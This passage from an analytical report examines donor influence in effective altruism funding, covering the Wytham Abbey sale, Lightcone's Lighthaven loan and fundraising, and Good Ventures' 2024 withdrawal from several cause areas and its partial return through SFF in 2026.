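*Abbey bought to be altruism retreat put on sale for £15m* (Neate, 2024) gives the price of the Abbey, a 27-bedroom house. Good Ventures lists two grants totaling £17,324,697, about $23.2 million, to buy, renovate and run it. That is $0.4 million more than Gleiberman reported, probably because Good Ventures updated its entry in October 2024.

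Lightcone borrowed $20 million from a Singapore company that Tallinn owns, according to the FTX estate's complaint. The loan covered the purchase and $3.5 million of renovations. Habryka describes the loan as a mortgage from Tallinn, and Protos quotes him as saying that no FTX money went into the purchase. The renovations went over budget, and SFF and Open Philanthropy supplied most of the extra money, about $3 million. This report's totals exclude the loan because Lightcone has to repay it.

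Tallinn had more formal power over Lighthaven than Open Philanthropy had over Wytham Abbey, because a lender can usually take a building if the borrower stops paying, while a donor can't normally take back a grant. But when Lightcone was short of money, it put off its $1 million interest payment for 2024 until the following year and kept the building.

The loan also makes Tallinn's support look larger than it was. In 2025 Lightcone paid two years of interest, about $2 million, while Tallinn awarded it $661,000 outright through SFF. If all the interest went to his company, Lightcone paid Tallinn more that year than he awarded it.

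### Who decided to sell Wytham Abbey

Open Philanthropy proposed the sale and Effective Ventures made the formal decision. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that the two organizations had agreed before the purchase that Open Philanthropy would ask for a sale if the venue turned out not to be cost-effective enough. Good Ventures' grant record describes a similar plan.

Max Daniel, who evaluated Wytham Abbey for Open Philanthropy, recommended that Open Philanthropy stop paying the running costs and that Effective Ventures sell the house. His colleagues approved the recommendation, and Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell. Effective Ventures' board then decided to do so, after what *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* calls "input from the Abbey's major donors".

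The board could have refused, but one commenter on the announcement pointed out that refusing would have damaged its relationship with its main funder and forced it to find someone else to pay for the venue. The commenter concluded that the choice wasn't really the board's.

Daniel compared the running costs with three benefits: cheaper events, events that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and better conversations at events. The venue would have comfortably met the standard Open Philanthropy used when it made the grant. But Open Philanthropy raised its standard in November 2022, when FTX's collapse left the field with less money. Daniel didn't expect the venue to improve enough to meet the new standard.

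Habryka thought the real reason for selling the house was reputation. Newspapers and critics had mocked it as a castle, and he argued that a movement built on cost-effectiveness shouldn't sell a useful building to look better. Daniel replied that reputation was among his ten most important considerations but not his top three, and that it mattered mainly because some groups might not want to hold events there. Berger regretted not objecting to the original grant, because the "effective altruist castle" had harmed people who had nothing to do with it.

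Daniel's account is the best evidence of why he recommended a sale, but it doesn't rule out that the donors' feelings mattered. He expected Open Philanthropy's leaders, and possibly Moskovitz and Tuna, to look unusually hard at any recommendation to keep paying. He thought this expectation had probably affected how long he spent looking for ways to save the project. The donors may therefore have influenced the outcome without telling him anything about the house.

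Protos' *FTX-linked Effective Ventures sells UK manor at $14.5M loss* reports that the manor's asking price fell from £15 million to £12 million and then to just under £6 million. The sale closed on 11 November 2025, about 18 months after the venue ran out of operating money. The loss on the purchase price was just under £9 million, or roughly $12 million, which is less than the $14.5 million in the headline.

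Habryka had warned that the house would stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss. He was largely right about the cost of selling, but that doesn't show keeping it open would have been better. One of the venue's original planners, whom Open Philanthropy had consulted, thought continued funding might look unwise by 2026 but wise by the early 2030s.

Effective Ventures first said the proceeds would go to "high-impact charities". In May 2024 it added that some would pay its own general costs, because it considered itself one. Open Philanthropy had expected the proceeds to replace some of its future grants to Effective Ventures, so part of the benefit may have returned to the donor. The announcement doesn't specify how Effective Ventures divided the money. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reports that the charity plans to wind down,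 so some of the proceeds may pay for closing it.

Under the five checks, the prior agreement counts as a condition, and Open Philanthropy probably supplied more than half of the charity's income that year. Effective Ventures also stopped running the venue after its funder asked, and cited the donors' input as part of the reason. This is enough to find that Open Philanthropy controlled the venue, but not Effective Ventures' other work. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy chose which events took place there.

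Dual roles are harder to check. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy had recently joined the British charity's board, but it is unclear from the announcement whether he took part in the decision.

### Good Ventures leaves several areas

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that its leaders had taken on too many subjects to give each enough attention, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also said that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

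These percentages measure the effect on the donor, but a grant that is negligible to Good Ventures can be a third of a small charity's budget.

*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* notes that neither funder published a list of the areas or organizations affected. Commenters compiled a partial list: wild animals, farmed shrimp and insects, gene editing, digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration), and building the rationality community around LessWrong and CFAR. Rethink Priorities, a research group that this report doesn't count as either an Oxford or a Bay Area organization, lost money for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another funder agreed to support its insect work through 2026.

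Lightcone is the only organization in this report's Bay Area tables that publicly described losing money because of the 2024 decision. Its losses had already begun in 2023, when, by Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy declined to fund anything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong, after about six months of delays. The 2024 decision ended support for LessWrong too.

Open Philanthropy's research had rated LessWrong highly. In 2020 it surveyed about 200 people whose work it considered promising and estimated that LessWrong cost $46 for each point of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours. Rose, who had worked on Lightcone's grants, warned that the survey mostly reached people who had benefited from such projects, but he still thought LessWrong had been strongly positive. He said Good Ventures left the area before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone.

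The decision had little visible effect in Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute studied digital minds, but its last listed grant came eight months before the announcement, and nobody has publicly connected the two. After the announcement, Open Philanthropy gave GovAI another $3.4 million and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative $5.4 million. Those grants fit Moskovitz's stated wish to give AI safety more of his attention.

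Good Ventures partly reversed the decision in October 2025, when it reopened funding for work on digital minds and agreed to consider some on macrostrategy. But FHI, which had worked on macrostrategy, had been closed for almost 18 months by then.

### Why Moskovitz withdrew

Moskovitz explained himself at length in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*. Habryka guessed that the main issues were the donors' reputation and how "weird" a project was. Moskovitz first called this basically right, then withdrew the comment because readers thought he meant only bad publicity.

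He gave broader reasons. Each grant used up his time, energy and political influence, and he felt responsible for what it supported whether or not he had chosen it. He had often disagreed with the results of grants and no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to defer to it. He had tried to exclude individual projects but couldn't tell when a grant was made which ones he would later regret.

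Moskovitz had a more specific objection to the rationality community, whose members value "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from the people and causes associated with it. He thought this made room for people with extreme views, and he didn't want to find again that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the community, even if funding it seemed likely to do more good than harm.

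It is hard to argue that a donor must pay for speech he finds repugnant. Habryka's best point was about how Moskovitz chose what to exclude. Lightcone worked on AI safety, a field Good Ventures still wanted to fund, but its ties to the rationality community made all its work ineligible. Habryka called this a blacklist of associations and conclusions. Moskovitz didn't adopt the word, but he agreed that he had needed "broad strokes" because he couldn't get to know every grantee.

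The decision also changed the relationship between the two funders. A commenter replying to lukeprog in *lukeprog's quick takes* recalled that Good Ventures had once approved almost every grant Open Philanthropy recommended. After 2024, a favorable opinion from Open Philanthropy's staff was no longer enough to get a grant approved.

Berger called the field's reliance on one donor a structural risk and invited others to fund the abandoned areas. In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy says it began advising other donors on a large scale in 2024, partly because Good Ventures was approaching its annual spending target.

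### Did other grantees become more cautious?

Habryka said the withdrawal had a chilling effect, meaning that people avoided subjects or associations that might cost them money. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* summarizes a related claim, that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, not just safe. The hosts call the episode one-sided and say they invited Open Philanthropy to respond.

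Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. His concession is weaker evidence than it seems, because he doesn't work in Open Philanthropy's office and was relying on Habryka's reading of how its staff felt. Neither man named a grantee who had dropped a project or kept quiet.

There is some independent evidence that grantees worry about this. An anonymous EA Forum commenter with complaints about Open Philanthropy's conduct wrote that even a small chance of being blacklisted was enough reason not to ask the funder about them, because the commenter's organization depended on its money. The complaints weren't about the 2024 withdrawal, so the comment can't show that the withdrawal made such fears worse.

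The lack of a public list probably did make them worse. A group that knows a funder has stopped supporting insect research can keep working on AI without concern, but one that has heard only that certain associations are unacceptable has to guess which conferences, colleagues and essays might count against it. Its safest course is to avoid more than the donor objects to.

Some people did speak up. Rose publicly recommended Lightcone to like-minded donors while working for the funder that could no longer support it. Habryka kept criticizing his two largest past funders. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he called SFF risk-averse and said that Coefficient Giving had largely given up the transparency that once made GiveWell trustworthy. He had little left to lose from Coefficient Giving, but SFF was still one of Lightcone's main funders.

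### How Lightcone replaced the money

Lightcone reduced its annual spending from about $8 million to about $3 million, and some of its staff took large pay cuts. Its three biggest funders had been the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. The first two had stopped funding it, and because of the FTX settlement, Tallinn was withholding half of what SFF recommended. Habryka estimated that only a sixth of Lightcone's 2022 funding was left.

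Individuals filled part of the gap. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each. In November 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million. By 19 January 2025 it had raised just over $2.1 million, more than the $2 million it thought it needed to avoid closing or making severe cuts.

Lighthaven's customers supplied even more, about $1.8 million in 2024 and $3.2 million in 2025. Its 2025 costs, including that year's interest, were $3.6 million, so donations had to cover only about $400,000. Wytham Abbey lent its rooms to organizers for free, so it had no paying customers when Open Philanthropy stopped funding it.

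Lightcone's other projects needed another $1.7 million in donations in 2025, and the overdue interest cost $1 million. A grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund, covered part of that interest, but Lightcone didn't give the amount. If Effective Ventures' British charity paid the grant, it was another direct flow from Oxford to the Bay Area.

Tallinn's support is easy to overestimate from SFF's list. The 2024 list includes $1,720,000 for Lightcone, with CFAR as the receiving charity. This grant probably paid for the FTX settlement, since it nearly matches the $1.7 million in help that Lightcone received and CFAR was one of the defendants. Without it, Lightcone's total for the year falls from $2,433,500 to $713,500.

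The 2025 entry is also too high. SFF lists a matching pledge of $650,000, which is 25% of $2.6 million. Lightcone told its donors that SFF would add only 12.5%, up to $325,000, because Tallinn was still withholding half. SFF's list must therefore show what the process recommended, not what Tallinn expected to pay.

Lightcone's close ties to SFF may also cost it money. Habryka says SFF strictly excludes recommenders with conflicts of interest, and that about half of SFF's recommenders can't recommend anything for Lightcone because they are friends of its staff. This suggests SFF has private rules on conflicts, though his account is the only evidence for how strictly it applies them.

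The second public appeal succeeded more narrowly. In late 2025 Habryka said that Lightcone would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone's donation page shows $1,457,155 raised toward a goal of $2 million. Gifts made elsewhere may not appear there, so Lightcone probably passed the $1.4 million threshold by more than $57,155.

### Moskovitz comes back through SFF

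In late 2025 Habryka still expected Lightcone to depend mainly on individual donors through 2026. Then Moskovitz gave it $3,011,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, about twice what the donation page had recorded. The table compares the fund's awards to Lightcone and the Oxford China Policy Lab, excluding matching pledges.

| Year | Lightcone, from Tallinn | Lightcone, from Moskovitz | The Lab, from Tallinn | The Lab, from Moskovitz |
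|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2,433,500 | – | $219,000 | – |
| 2025 | $661,000 | – | $480,000 | – |
| 2026 | $178,000 | $3,011,000 | $149,000 | $1,246,000 |

The award shows that Moskovitz's departure wasn't permanent, at least for this recipient. It doesn't show that he changed his mind about the rationality community, since CFAR, which also belongs to that community, received $5,000 from Tallinn in the same round and nothing from Moskovitz. The money also came through a different process, so the award doesn't show that Coefficient Giving can recommend Lightcone to Good Ventures again.

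It is also poor evidence that Lightcone gave in. In 2025 Lightcone still ran LessWrong and Lighthaven and hosted gatherings for the rationality community. It also built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, and helped MIRI promote a book. That work may have made Lightcone more attractive to a donor focused on AI, but Habryka describes it as a continuation of what Lightcone was already trying to do. Neither SFF's list nor Lightcone's public appeals mention Moskovitz asking for anything in return.

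The Lab is a useful comparison with Lightcone because Open Philanthropy's tables list no grant for it, so it had no such funding to lose in 2024. Its funding still changed much as Lightcone's did in 2026. Tallinn's outright award fell by about 70% at both organizations, and Moskovitz provided 94% of Lightcone's total and 89% of the Lab's.

Tallinn hadn't necessarily lost interest in either. Under SFF's process, a large award from Moskovitz leaves less reason to spend Tallinn's money on the same organization. By the same logic, Tallinn might give more if Moskovitz left again. But Tallinn's awards to the Lab have never exceeded $480,000 in a year, excluding pledges, so he would have to give it much more than he has before to replace $1,246,000.

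### Giving orders, leaving and being replaced

Only Wytham Abbey comes close to a donor giving an order. Even there, Effective Ventures had agreed before it took the money that the donor could end the arrangement. Its board gave up some freedom when it accepted those terms in 2022, and it faced the consequences in 2024.

No one has reported that Moskovitz gave Lightcone any orders, but the lack of his money still changed its work. Habryka said he stopped developing Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to attract new donors to the field, in large part because Open Philanthropy would fund only LessWrong. He also said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged the project for years. Moskovitz replied that he wanted more donors too and was sorry if this had happened. Open Philanthropy may have thought that Tallinn should pay, which Habryka agreed was reasonable. The episode nearly passes the check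 for changes in work, but declining to fund a project is weaker than asking a charity to drop it, and Lightcone has since returned to similar work with Lightcone Commons.

A donor who can't give orders can still have a veto if nobody else will pay. Moskovitz wrote that his "apparent power" came from the lack of other funders, "not from structural control", and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board. Resource dependence theory supports his explanation, but by the same reasoning, leaving the board would change little, because the staff would still have to ask what he was willing to fund as long as Good Ventures supplied most of the money.

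He had once considered a stronger remedy, giving a large sum to an independent grantmaker that would make its own choices. His team persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible for those choices. Open Philanthropy had already learned this in San Francisco, where critics blamed it for supporting a controversial district attorney because it had once funded unrelated work by a group that later backed him.

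Lightcone survived because it had paying customers, thousands of readers who could donate, and a lender willing to wait to be paid $1 million. Most research groups have none of these. Even so, it nearly shut down, and the 2026 award has made it dependent on Moskovitz again. He gave about $1 million more than Lightcone had said it needed to raise for the whole year, so unless it saves some of that money, losing him again would leave a larger gap than its readers have ever filled.
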